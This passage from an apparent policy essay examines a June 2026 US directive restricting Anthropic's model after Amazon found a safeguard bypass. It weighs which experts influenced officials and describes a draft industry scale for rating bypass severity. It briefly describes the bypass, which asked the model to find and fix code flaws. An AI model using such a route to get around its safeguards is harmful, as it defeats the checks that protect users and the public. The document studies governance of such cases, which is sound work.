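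The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had built a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The security experts had argued that the problem didn't justify the controls, but Anthropic fixed it anyway, so the outcome is better evidence that the government influenced Anthropic than that the experts influenced the government. On 26 June OpenAI also limited public access to its newest model after talks with the administration.

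Governance scholars and lawyers could have helped with questions that testing Fable would not answer. Lawyers disagree, for example, about whether a foreigner who uses a model on American servers has received an export, since the software never leaves the country. Four House members from both parties raised similar issues in a letter on 18 June (U.S. House, 2026). They asked what evidence the department required, whether rival models had the same abilities, what Anthropic would have to do to regain access, and which outside evaluators had taken part. They had spoken to unnamed "relevant experts", so some experts evidently had access to Congress while the executive branch was making the decisions.

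### Belfield's conditions

Belfield used five conditions from Cross, under which an expert community is more likely to persuade officials, to explain the successes of AI researchers and campaigners up to 2019. These conditions also help explain why RAND had a part in the 2023 order while governance scholars are missing from the record of June 2026.

| Condition | RAND and the 2023 order | Governance scholars and the June 2026 directive |
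|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and politically important | Yes: ChatGPT was less than a year old | Yes: officials and Anthropic disagreed about the danger |
| The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them | Yes: RAND sent recommendations, and Matheny had worked in the White House | None on record, while company executives spoke to senior officials |
| The field has respected numbers, a technical subject, and goals that fit the institutions' own | Partly: a compute threshold supplied a number | Partly: tests existed, but no agreed scale for the severity of a bypass |
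| The experts act early, or while specialists are still working out the details | Yes: officials were still drafting | No: about a day passed between Jassy's call and the directive |
| The experts are credible and more united than their rivals | Mostly, for that White House, though Cruz disagreed | Unknown: no group of scholars took part |

Access and timing account for most of the difference between the two columns, but they are hard to separate, because a scholar whom Bessent already knew and trusted could have given him an opinion within the day. Two cases are also too few to test the conditions, particularly when the size of RAND's influence is in dispute.

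In 2020 Belfield expected persuasion to become harder as views on AI became more fixed and the issue more political, though he doubted the opportunity would disappear. Cruz's letter and the change of institutes in 2025 fit that forecast. So does the June directive, which followed months of open hostility between the administration and Anthropic over military uses of its models.

### Do officials still need an intermediary?

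Anthropic could reach the government in June without an intermediary. It says it had worked for ten weeks with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and the security agencies on the order that Trump signed on 2 June. Officials still had no shared way to judge how serious the bypass was.

Officials also mostly heard from people with a stake in the decision. CNAS (2025) had warned in November that expertise in advanced AI was still concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government trying to catch up. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and uses its models, so even its motives were mixed. An official in that position needs advice from someone who understands the technology and gains nothing from the decision, which is a different service from an introduction.

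The work on a common standard shows where such a person could help. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria: how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily somebody could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique added almost nothing, so it would score low on the first. But it could score high on the last, because it consisted essentially of asking the model to find and fix flaws in a piece of code, which many people might think of. The final rating depends on how much each criterion counts. Engineers can measure all four, but deciding which matters most when a government is considering a shutdown is a policy question, and so far the companies are drafting the answer.

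The policy analyst Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States needs a permanent agency to review the security of AI models, with emergency powers milder than a shutdown and protection against capture by companies. He answers the fear that companies would control such an agency by arguing that they have more control without one, since officials may act on one company's claim that nobody independent has checked. He published this in July, after the government had lifted the controls, so it could influence only later cases.

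Independent scholars also need evidence to work from. In an August letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration whether outside experts could take part in testing the most advanced models, and under what legal authority. If outside experts can't take part, and CAISI keeps its evaluations secret, scholars at GovAI or CSET will have to judge new models mainly from what the developers choose to publish.
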